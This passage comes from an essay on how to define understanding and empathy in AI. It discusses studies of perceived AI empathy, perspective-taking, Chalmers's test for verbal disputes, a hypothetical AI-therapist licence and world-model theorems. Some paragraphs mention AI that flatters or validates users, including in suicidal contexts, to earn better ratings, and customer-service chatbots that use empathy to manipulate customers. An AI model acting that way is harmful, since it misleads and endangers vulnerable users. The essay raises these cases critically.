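| Doctor | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Answers written by ChatGPT were rated about one point higher than answers written by doctors, whichever label they had. Labeling an answer as a doctor's rather than a chatbot's raised its rating by about 0.3, so the words mattered roughly three times as much as the label. The estimate for the label is probably less reliable. After Ruben and colleagues excluded about 1,000 people, including those who misremembered the label, the groups who believed a doctor had written the answer were about twice as large as the others.

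In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 participants in which AI wrote every reply. In the first study, participants described a recent emotional experience, waited a minute and received a reply supposedly from either another participant or an AI. They rated the supposedly human replies 0.34 standard deviations more empathic than those attributed to AI. In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, Zhao (2025) repeated this study with a different model and 272 participants, and the difference was 0.47 standard deviations.

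One explanation is that people distrust anything from a machine. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* supports this to some extent, because labelling advice as coming from AI lowered ratings of its reliability about as much as ratings of its empathy. But general distrust doesn't explain another of Rubin and colleagues' results, described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* The label made almost no difference when the replies focused on understanding the person's emotions, but it did make a difference when they focused on sharing the feeling or on caring. We would expect this if people think a machine can work out how they feel but can't share the feeling or care.

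#### What counts as the output

The label's effect creates a problem for the results definition, because applying that definition depends on what we count as the output. If the output is the text, the label is irrelevant and two identical replies must be equally empathic, but then the recipient no longer decides how empathic a reply is.

If empathy is judged by its effect on the recipient, ChatGPT's answers became more empathic when Ruben and colleagues told people that a doctor had written them. This is strange, because lying about who wrote an answer shouldn't make a machine more empathic. The definition can also underrate people's empathy. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, point out that a parent's empathy for a child doesn't lose its value because the child doubts it.

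A better version would count only the effect on people who know whether a human or an AI is answering them. This rules out success by deception, and language models still do fairly well. In Ruben and colleagues' study, correctly labelled answers scored 3.30 when they came from ChatGPT and 2.58 when they came from doctors. A 2024 study by Yin and colleagues, which Ovsyannikova and colleagues summarise, found that people felt equally heard by AI and by humans when the labels were accurate.

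But people who know the source often prefer a human. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose a human or an AI before each reply. Across four studies, participants chose a human between 57% and 62% of the time, yet rated the AI replies they received as more empathic than the human ones. In the last study, the replies were about events in the participants' own lives. Some of Rubin and colleagues' participants even chose to wait for a human to read what they had written when the human wasn't going to reply, which they would have had no reason to do if they only wanted to receive comforting words.

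Feeling understood is also a risky standard because a system can meet it by agreeing with everything. Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Association for Psychological Science that validating language can be very harmful in the wrong context, such as when someone is considering suicide. The stated range should therefore include people who need to hear something unwelcome, and the test should measure how they feel about the reply both a minute and a month later.

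### Taking another person's perspective

On the process definition, X has to work out how things look to Y. Psychologists often test one part of this with a story about two girls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne then moves the marble to a box. The person being tested is asked where Sally will look when she returns. To answer "in the basket", they have to keep track of what Sally saw and therefore believes, rather than where the marble is.

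A language model's correct answer to this question is poor evidence of perspective-taking, because the model may have memorised the story, which is famous. To test for it, researchers would need new stories with a different structure.

Some "empathic" machines aren't designed to take a person's perspective. Schaich Borg and Read describe systems that classify a person's emotion from video of their face and choose a suitable response, without representing anything the person sees or believes. Suppose a happy man is walking towards his gate at the airport, unaware that the airline has cancelled his flight. The system can detect that he is happy but can't predict his disappointment, because it doesn't represent what he knows about the flight. It might still pass a results test on photographs of faces.

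Language models have a better claim to empathy, since they can infer what a person believes from what that person writes. But Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, thinks their success has a mundane explanation. In his view, a model blends what millions of people have written to comfort each other, which smooths out individual mistakes. He compares this to a livestock fair in 1906 where hundreds of people guessed the weight of a cow and the average guess was remarkably accurate.

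This may well explain why the replies sound so polished, but it doesn't settle whether the model takes the person's perspective. An average of all the world's condolences wouldn't fit any particular person's situation. Yet Ruben and colleagues' coders, who didn't know that any of the answers came from AI, scored ChatGPT's higher than the doctors' for personalised, active listening (2.41 against 1.56 on a three-point scale). The model must therefore have some way of selecting what suits the person, and whether this amounts to perspective-taking depends on how it does so.

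#### Representations of emotion in a model

Researchers can investigate that mechanism with the same tools they used on Othello-GPT, the network that tracked the state of a board game. Suppose a probe could detect from a model's activations that a user was ashamed, though the user had never said so. Suppose also that replacing "ashamed" with "angry" in those activations changed the reply as expected. This would be good evidence that the model infers what the user feels and uses that inference, as the process definition requires. It would also satisfy a properties definition of understanding that requires only a representation that the model uses.

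A representation of the user's sadness inside a model would be much weaker evidence of affective empathy than of cognitive empathy, because representing that someone is sad is different from being sad. A model needs some representation of grief to write a convincing funeral scene, but it doesn't follow that the model grieves.

More relevant evidence would be a state that worked in the model as sadness works in us. It might arise when the user was hurt, last into the next task and change what the model chose to do. A functionalist might accept such a state as sadness. Someone who thinks that sharing a feeling requires phenomenal experience would still want to know whether the state felt like anything, which these tools can't show.

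### Arguments that empathy needs feeling or concern

The psychologist Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, argued in 2023 that AI will never convey the essence of human empathy. Tagesson and Stenseke discuss two of her reasons. One is that when people learn that AI wrote a message, they can no longer sense that anyone shares their pain or joy. The other is that receiving empathy from a person shows you that you matter to them, because human empathy is limited and takes effort, while a machine's reply takes no effort.

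Tagesson and Stenseke answer Perry's first reason by saying that attitudes change, and that people may come to accept artificial empathy, particularly from a system that treats one person as more important than anyone else. But if attitudes changed and the machines didn't, someone who holds the properties definition would say that people had become mistaken. If you found out that a friend's thoughtful birthday messages came from an app that he set up years ago and never looks at, you would be disappointed because of what you had learned about him. Getting used to the messages wouldn't mean that he was thinking of you. Perry's first reason is therefore only as strong as the belief that the machine doesn't share anything.

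Her second reason is that effort is evidence of caring. If a busy friend spends an hour listening to you, that is a sign that she cares, because she could have spent the hour on something else. A chatbot that would listen to anyone for an hour gives no such sign. But effort isn't part of empathy itself. Some people find it easy to be warm and attentive, and we don't think they have less empathy than people who struggle. Recipients also may not judge effort accurately, since Wenger and colleagues' participants thought more effort had gone into the AI replies than into the human ones.

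Schaich Borg and Read report that Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather argued in 2022 that some parts of empathy are unconscious, but that communicating genuine care requires conscious attention to the patient. If they are right, a machine without consciousness could have parts of empathy but could not do everything a good doctor's empathy does.

The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn sets out the strictest requirements, in The Conversation. She holds that genuine empathy has to meet three conditions:

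- The empathiser feels what it is like to have the other person's emotion.
- The empathiser has the emotion only because the other person does, and it suits the other person's situation better than their own.
- The empathiser is at least dimly aware that the feeling is about someone else.

The second condition excludes parents who are both delighted by their child's progress, because each has their own reason to be delighted. The third excludes a toddler who cries because another toddler is crying. Misselhorn concludes that machines fail the first condition, and so can't empathise, because they don't know what it's like to feel anything.

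That conclusion follows if machines have no experience. Most people probably believe that today's models have none, and they may be right, but there is no accepted way to test for experience. A safer conclusion is that we have no good evidence that any machine meets her first condition.

### The psychopath and the exhausted nurse

Misselhorn compares machines that simulate empathy to the popular idea of a psychopath, someone who reads other people's emotions well, imitates empathy and uses both to manipulate them. For example, a swindler might befriend a lonely widow for her savings while feeling nothing for her. He notices that she hates being pitied, so he asks for her advice instead, and she feels better understood than she has for years.

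A nurse at the end of a double shift might feel nothing but tiredness when a frightened patient asks whether his operation will hurt. She could still work out that he is really afraid of not waking up, and calm him by explaining how the anaesthetist will watch over him. Such cases are probably not rare, as Ovsyannikova and colleagues note that health professionals may give up some of their ability to empathise to avoid burning out.

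| | Makes the person feel understood | Takes their perspective | Shares the feeling | Cares about them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swindler | Yes, while it suits him | Yes | No | No |
| Nurse | Yes | Yes | Not that evening | Yes |
| Language model | Often, in short written exchanges | Probably, to some extent | No good evidence | Disputed |

The swindler meets the process definition, and he meets the results definition if the range of situations ends before the money disappears. Most people would still say that he has no empathy for the widow. *The Way to a Definition* goes further, calling an "empathic torturer", who uses his insight to cause more pain, a contradiction in terms. One could defend the results definition by extending the range to situations where he gains nothing from kindness, such as the day after the widow loses her savings. The swindler would fail then, but we already think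 he lacks something before that day, while he is still behaving as an empathic person would.

Like the swindler, the nurse didn't share the other person's feelings, but we judge her very differently. This makes it hard to argue that shared feeling is what the swindler lacks. It seems natural to say that the nurse was kind and cared about the patient. Some people would add that she was too tired for empathy, and others would call what she did empathy of the best kind. She differs from the swindler in that she wanted the patient to be all right for his own sake. If we had to require only one property, these two cases would support choosing concern over shared feeling.

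This matters for machines because concern may be easier to investigate than experience. The nurse's concern that evening was something like a settled aim, not a feeling. It guided what she noticed and did, and she would have kept to it if nobody had been watching. A machine could have such an aim, and researchers could look for it by checking whether the machine still acts in a person's interest when flattery would earn it a better rating. Someone who thinks the nurse's aim counts as concern only because she is capable of feeling, and would feel more after a night's sleep, will not accept the machine's aim as concern.

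Some "empathic" products are more like the swindler. Schaich Borg and Read describe customer-service chatbots whose empathy serves mainly to keep customers. In one experiment, researchers programmed a system to apologise for a mistake by saying that the customer must think it stupid, hoping that customers would restrain their annoyance. Misselhorn notes that a machine, unlike a psychopath, has designers who choose its purposes. In these cases, the company may lack concern for customers as much as the machine does.

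### Different capabilities for different uses

Schaich Borg and Read propose that developers ask which capabilities a particular use requires, instead of looking for the one true definition of empathy. They list 17 features that appear in definitions of empathy, including knowing what the other person believes, being accurate, being conscious and showing vulnerability. They apply the list to three medical uses: answering questions online, assisting elderly or disabled people, and providing care in which the patient needs to feel truly cared for.

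If the assistant has to guide a disoriented man home from a walk, it needs to know whether he has noticed the traffic lights and can hear its instructions, which an online question answerer would rarely need to know. If he refuses his pills, it needs a fairly detailed idea of what he believes about them and how he feels, while a question answerer could often manage with a rough idea of whether the person was frightened. Schaich Borg and Read think that the assistant doesn't need to be conscious or to share the man's feelings. It might do better if it imitated someone who shared them, for instance by saying that it really wants him to stay healthy, but he might find that eerie or dishonest.

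The care provider, by contrast, would need real feelings that respond to the patient's welfare under the criteria that Schaich Borg and Read adopt, and they say that nobody currently knows how to build such a system. They require real feelings partly because they aim to help patients without misleading them. A patient who wrongly believed that a machine cared about her might get the same medical benefit. To prevent such mistakes, they suggest that each system carry something like a nutrition label listing which features of empathy it has.

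This proposal is useful because patients learn much more from the label "infers what you believe; does not feel" than from "empathic". Developers can also use it to choose by purpose, but it doesn't settle whether the man's assistant empathises with him, a question Schaich Borg and Read deliberately set aside.

### Why empathy differs from understanding

Someone can consistently accept a results definition of understanding and reject one of empathy. To an engineer who wants to know whether a bridge will hold, a correct calculation is just as useful whoever or whatever produced it. But a lonely person who wants somebody to care about her doesn't get that from good messages if nobody cares. The study of labels on medical advice found a similar contrast on a small scale. Labeling the advice as coming from AI lowered its ratings for empathy but not for how easy it was to understand.

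Whether an answer is correct also doesn't depend on the person who asks. For example, 36 plus 59 is 95 regardless of what the questioner thinks. Comforting replies have no comparable standard of correctness, so researchers ask people how the replies made them feel. Those feelings depend partly on what people believe about the source.

The contrast is weaker for cognitive empathy, which is understanding someone's thoughts and feelings. Anyone who thinks right answers are enough for understanding arithmetic or history should probably say the same about understanding why a widow hates being pitied. They can still refuse to call a machine compassionate, because compassion involves wanting something for the other person. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding needs consciousness, but it is harder to deny that sharing someone's grief involves feeling something.

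Empathic replies also often describe the speaker. Taken as more than a polite formula, "I'm sorry to hear that" is true only if the speaker is sorry. "It's natural to be concerned", which ChatGPT wrote in the 2023 study, is instead about the patient, and we can check it without knowing anything about ChatGPT. If someone adapted Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition to empathy and gave marks only for true statements, they would have to find out what was going on inside the system before marking "I'm sorry to hear that".

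## Whether the choice of definition is more than a choice of words

In people, the abilities associated with understanding usually occur together, as Queloz and Beckmann note. Someone who can explain how a disease spreads can generally also predict where it will spread next and what a vaccine would change. They usually reach their answers by a familiar kind of process, and they are conscious. As long as the right outputs, processes and properties nearly always occurred together, one word could cover all of them, and people rarely had to say which they meant.

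Exceptions such as Clever Hans and paralysed patients were rare, but language models have made them common. GPT-4o could explain a rhyme scheme and then fail to follow it, which few people would do.

The word "heavy" is a similar case. On Earth, whatever is harder to lift is also harder to get moving, so people had little need to separate the two. On the Moon, a toolbox is about six times easier to lift than on Earth, but just as hard to accelerate. Physicists use "weight" for what makes it hard to lift and "mass" for what makes it hard to accelerate, and nobody thinks they still need to settle whether the toolbox is really heavy. Perhaps "understanding" also only needs to be replaced with separate words for the different things it covers.

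### Banning the word

Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, offers a way to tell whether a dispute is only about words. He begins with the philosopher William James's story of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the trunk between them. The question is whether the man goes round the squirrel. He passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but he never gets behind it. People who know both facts can disagree only about what "go round" means.

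Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because people disagree about what a word means. To test for this, we ban the word and its synonyms, and ask both sides to state a part of the original dispute that they still disagree about. If they can, the dispute was at least partly about the world, and if they can't, it was probably verbal. The test can fail when a dispute is about something so basic that we have no other words for it. Chalmers thinks consciousness and moral obligation are like this. For example, two people might agree about everything a mouse's brain and body do and still disagree about whether it is conscious. If we banned "conscious" and its synonyms, they would still disagree but would have no way to state the disagreement.

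Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists who disagree about whether an AI system understands anxiety. Dr A cites the system's excellent benchmark scores. Dr M cites a decoding technique that has found key features of anxiety represented inside the system. Dr E looks at the system's training and its interactions in the world, and Dr P looks at whether it experiences anxiety.

We can apply Chalmers's test to "this model understands anxiety" by banning "understands" and giving each scientist a separate word. The model A-understands anxiety if it deals well with questions about it, and M-understands anxiety if it has and uses suitable representations. It E-understands anxiety if it learned about it through the right contact with anxious people, and P-understands anxiety if it has felt anxious. According to *Forms of Understanding in Artificial Intelligence* (Defays, 2026), Chalmers made a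 similar distinction in a 2023 talk between being able to explain a thing, being able to use it, and having the experience of understanding it.

Suppose the four agree that the system A-understands and M-understands anxiety, has learned about it only from text, and has never felt it. If Dr A still says that the system understands anxiety and Dr P still says that it doesn't, they are like the people arguing about the squirrel. They could insist that they disagree about which of these is *really* understanding. Chalmers answers that once people agree on everything else, only questions about the word remain, such as how their community uses it.

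Real scientists seldom agree on so much, and several disagreements would remain under the ban. Dr A may predict that the system will recognise anxiety in a patient who complains only of chest pain, while Dr M, after looking inside, predicts that it won't. A trial could settle that. They may also disagree about what the system's representations are like. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Ellie Pavlick's argument that researchers should study such representations, and not rely on thought experiments alone, to find out whether they have the structure that contact with the world is supposed to provide. Dr P may have a real disagreement about experience with someone who thinks the system feels anxious. And all four may disagree about whether a frightened person should rely on the system.

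Surveys that use the word "understand" can't separate these disagreements. In a 2022 survey that *Agentic Large Language Models* cites, about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Some of the others may have expected less of the models, and some may have expected the same but required more for understanding. In a 2023 review of the debate, Mitchell and Krakauer suggested that the question may have no single answer.

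Queloz and Beckmann argue that the dispute is about more than words. In their example, a doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis stops using the word "understand" and talks only of pattern-matching. She still has to distinguish patterns that follow the causes of the disease from patterns in medical phrasing. Once she trusts only the first kind, they argue, she has brought back the concept of understanding "in all but name".

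Banning the word therefore doesn't remove the doctor's problem. She can now state it without the word, which is the result Chalmers's test should give when a dispute has some substance. The argument doesn't settle which definition she should adopt. She could check whether the model's answers depend on the causes of the disease, hold up in new cases, or fit together, and a model might pass one of these checks and fail another.

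### Choosing a definition by purpose

If a word like "understanding" has several possible meanings and none is the real one, we can pick whichever serves us best. Chen and colleagues suggest that the best choice depends on what the system is for. When it is a tool, performance may be all that matters. Someone using a program to find out which dishes on a foreign menu contain peanuts has little reason to care how it works. When the system is an object of study, a definition based on internal structure is more useful. Chess players who examine a program to learn its strategies, for example, would find none in a lookup table of good moves. For a social partner, such as a companion or therapist, history and experience plausibly matter more, since a widow talking about her husband may want a listener who knew him.

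We already adjust the word "understand" to our purposes when we talk about people. Wilkenfeld (2019) points out in *Understanding as Compression* that whether someone understands logic may depend on whether we are deciding if they should pass a course or run a university's logic programme. This only partly supports choosing a definition by purpose, because the two decisions may require different amounts of understanding rather than different definitions of it.

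#### Licensing an AI therapist

An AI therapist is both a tool and a social partner, so its purpose doesn't pick out one definition. Suppose a law allows a regulator to license an AI therapist only if the system "understands anxiety". In a trial with 1,000 anxious patients, the system responds well to all 980 who say they feel worried or afraid, but to only 10 of the 20 who mention only chest pain or dizziness. Its success rate is 99%. In a heart clinic where a fifth of the anxious patients mention only physical symptoms, the rate would fall to 90%.

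Researchers find that the system accurately represents how worry leads people to avoid things but uses this representation only after certain phrases appear. It learned from text, had treated nobody before the trial, and gives no sign of feeling anything. If the pass mark is 95%, the regulator's decision depends on the definition as follows.

| Definition the law uses | Decision | What could change it |
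|---|---|---|
| Results, for patients like those in the trial | Grant | A worse result in a larger trial |
| Results, for patients at the heart clinic | Refuse | Better responses to physical complaints |
| Process | Refuse | Evidence that it works out what is wrong whatever the phrasing |
| Properties, if a stored representation is enough | Grant | Evidence that the representation is wrong |
| Properties, if experience is required | Refuse or postpone | An accepted test for experience |
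| Results in the trial, plus a causal history of treating patients | Postpone | A period of supervised practice |

The facts are the same in every row, so an argument between the company and its opponents could be entirely verbal and still decide whether anyone gets treatment. Chalmers doesn't count every verbal dispute as *merely* verbal, because somebody has to settle what the words in a law or a contract mean.

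Legislators could avoid much of the problem by removing the word "understands". They could instead require the system to recognise anxiety however patients describe it, pass difficult cases to a human and tell patients that it is a machine. Dr A and Dr M could then probably agree on a limited licence that excludes patients with unexplained physical symptoms. Dr P might accept it too, but oppose advertising the system as a therapist that "knows how you feel". If the system could also prescribe drugs, mistakes would be more dangerous, and even a regulator who defined understanding by results might want evidence about the process. The risks and benefits to patients seem a better basis for the decision than the meaning of "understands", although one benefit some patients want is somebody who cares about them.

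### Whether some definitions are wrong

People once knew water only as the clear, drinkable liquid in rivers and wells, and many thought it was an element. Chemists then discovered that it is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen. Anyone who still insisted that water was an element was mistaken, not just using the word differently. Philosophers call water a natural kind, a group whose members share a nature that science can discover. If understanding is also a natural kind, we can't choose its definition to suit ourselves.

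Hilary Kornblith holds this view of knowledge. *A Pluralist Account of Knowledge as a Natural Kind* explains that he draws on cognitive ethology, the study of animal minds and behaviour, to conclude that knowledge requires reliably produced true belief. On a similar theory of understanding, the word "understanding" would, like "fish", refer to whatever explains people's success with new problems. If that turned out to be a certain kind of internal model, the results definition would be mistaken in the same way as the definition of water as "clear, drinkable liquid".

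Pluralists can reply that one word may cover several natural kinds. Jade, for example, turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look much alike. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, even people who believe in natural kinds disagree about whether there are few or many. *A Pluralist Account of Knowledge as a Natural Kind* criticises Kornblith for relying on a single science and revises his theory in a pluralist direction.

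Defays distinguishes four forms of understanding but concedes that they may differ only in degree, since several of them seem to emerge when a model simply learns language. Emerging from the same training is weak evidence that they are the same thing. Children learn reading and arithmetic at the same school, and some become much better at one than the other.

A bigger difficulty for the natural-kind view is that our clearest examples of understanding are people, who have the outputs, process, representations, history and experience all at once. Scientists might discover which of these explains success with new problems, and that would be a good reason to call that feature understanding. But someone who cares about experience could reply that they never used the word to mean success with new problems.

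Chalmers would advise both sides to talk about explanatory roles instead. Someone who says that understanding is an internal model could say that internal models explain success in new cases. That discovery would be just as important under another name. This seems right, but names still affect what people study and how well they communicate. Linda Zagzebski, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, worries that neglect of understanding fragments the word's meaning, that this fragmentation then seems to justify more neglect, and that the concept may eventually disappear. If every laboratory used its own definition without stating it, a hospital would learn very little from a claim that a model understood medicine.

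#### Definitions that suit the people who choose them

Choosing a definition by purpose also lets interested parties pick the one that benefits them. A company could advertise that its AI therapist understands patients because it scores well on tests, then, after a patient is harmed, tell a court that nobody expects a machine without feelings to understand anyone. An association of human therapists could insist that understanding requires conscious experience, which no machine can currently show it has, and so keep out a competitor that would have helped people.

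Chen and colleagues draw a comparison with the debate about fairness in AI, where conflicting definitions also led to different conclusions. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica criticised a program that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, the program had rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The company that sold it answered that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending regardless of race. Both descriptions could be true of the same data, but each side treated a different one as the test of fairness, and the company's choice favoured its own product.

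A pluralist can reply that the regulator, not the applicant, should choose the definition and publish it before the trial begins. The company shouldn't be able to use one definition in its advertisements and another in court. Even an honestly chosen definition can mislead patients, because those who hear that a system "understands" may expect far more than the trial tested, as with Armstrong's narrow definition of belief.

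These rules would stop the company but not the association of therapists, which could hold its definition openly and consistently. To answer the association, we would have to argue that patients need competent help more than they need a therapist who has felt anxious. We would need this argument about patients even if everyone agreed that understanding had one true definition, because the association could claim that its definition was the true one.

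### Combining the definitions

We could combine several definitions instead of choosing one. Wilkenfeld argued in *Muddy understanding* (2017) that accurate representation and ability both make understanding better, and that they are separate standards for judging it. LOOK-UP might do better on accuracy where it has an entry, and EQUATION might do better on ability. There would then be no obvious way to say which understands falling objects more.

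*Understanding as Compression* combines the two. Wilkenfeld describes students who have crammed for a logic exam and may have memorised a derivation of 20 or 30 steps that their teacher couldn't recite. The teacher remembers some basic facts and rules and can rebuild the derivation from them. A fellow student of Wilkenfeld's once memorised an entire proof and would have been lost if he had forgotten a single step.

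Wilkenfeld thinks the teacher's ability to rebuild the derivation is itself understanding, not just a result of it. Roughly, in a given context, one person understands something better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate description. Understanding in this sense therefore requires a representation, a process for unpacking it, and useful results.

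The length of a description includes whatever its general rule leaves unexplained, as in Freeborn's test for memorisation. Suppose 22 measurements lie close to a parabola, with some random error. Describing them exactly takes 25 numbers, three for the parabola and 22 for the errors. A polynomial of degree ten, which is a much wavier curve, takes only 11. If it fits the points closely enough, it is the shorter description, but it will probably predict new measurements badly because it has also fitted the errors. Wilkenfeld accepts that the wavy curve gives more understanding of these 22 measurements if we care about no others, but the parabola gives more understanding of how they fit into the wider world. The verdict therefore depends on the stated range, as it does under the results definition.

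It is hard to say which kinds of compression should count as understanding. A person might shorten a proof by noticing repeated strings of symbols, which wouldn't help them understand it. Wilkenfeld replies that the definition is about people, who could rarely store a proof that way.

That reply doesn't work for machines, since Wilkenfeld agrees that such patterns are a fine way for a computer to store a proof. Anyone who applies the definition to a language model has to rely much more on the requirement for useful information, to ensure that a program that can only reproduce its stored proof gets little credit for understanding. *Compressing Graphs* suggests another possible answer by combining compression with the idea that understanding has a connected structure, like a network.

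Defining understanding as compression also leaves out experience and history. By that definition, two systems with the same compact description of anxiety would understand it equally well, even if only one had ever felt anxious or met an anxious person. Dr P and Dr E would therefore be no more satisfied than before.

### Whether demanding tests make the definitions agree

Dr A and Dr M may have less to argue about if tests demand enough generalisation. Chen and colleagues ask whether accounts based on abilities and accounts based on internal models would then converge in practice. The designer of such a test has to decide which changes should affect the answer. Repainting a falling object should not change the answer, but adding a parachute should. A program that gets all such variations right has to respond to the same things that a good model of falling would include.

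Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this for agents that pursue goals in *General agents contain world models*. The agent acts in a simplified world with a finite number of states, where each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. It receives goals of up to n steps, and its chance of achieving any of them is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Anyone who knows what the agent would do for each goal can then estimate the probabilities that govern its world.

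For example, suppose a robot can aim for a door to open more than 60 times in 100 pushes, or for it to open 60 times or fewer. A competent robot will choose whichever is more likely. We then repeat the choice with other numbers in place of 60. If the robot switches from "more than" to "or fewer" at about 70, it is acting as if each push has a 70% chance of opening the door.

When n is greater than 1, the error in the estimate of a probability P is at most

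√[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.5 and the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most 0.1 for goals of up to 101 steps and 0.01 for goals of up to 10,001 steps. Longer goals therefore require a more accurate model. The proof fails for an agent that only has to get the next step right, and Richens and colleagues show that such an agent's choices provide no useful information about the probabilities. Even a capable agent may know little about very rare events.

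The theorem supports convergence, but only with a weak version of the properties definition. The theorem holds regardless of how the agent works, so it would also apply to a lookup table that listed a good action for every situation and goal. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that we can view even a policy (a rule for choosing actions) as implicitly containing a model of the world. Someone who thinks understanding requires a representation the agent itself uses will not be satisfied with one that an outsider could reconstruct.

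The results and process definitions therefore still classify Block's conversation machine differently, though no one will ever build it. They should usually classify real systems the same way when those systems succeed across a wide range of new cases, unless the process definition requires one particular method, such as carrying the 1 in addition.

The definitions leave more room for disagreement when a system fails. Queloz and Beckmann warn that a language model may have a sound procedure even when its answer is disappointing, because its other mechanisms can override that procedure. Suppose the AI therapist has a reliable mechanism for recognising panic, but a cruder one that reacts to the words "chest pain" overrides it. By the results definition, the system doesn't understand panic in patients who use those words. It doesn't by the process definition either, because the crude mechanism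 produces the answer. By the pure properties definition, it may understand their panic. This difference is useful in practice, since the developers could try to weaken the crude mechanism instead of retraining the system from scratch.

No test of generalisation would satisfy Dr E or Dr P. Even if a therapist who has had panic attacks and one who has only read about them responded equally well to every patient, a patient could reasonably want to know which one she was talking to.
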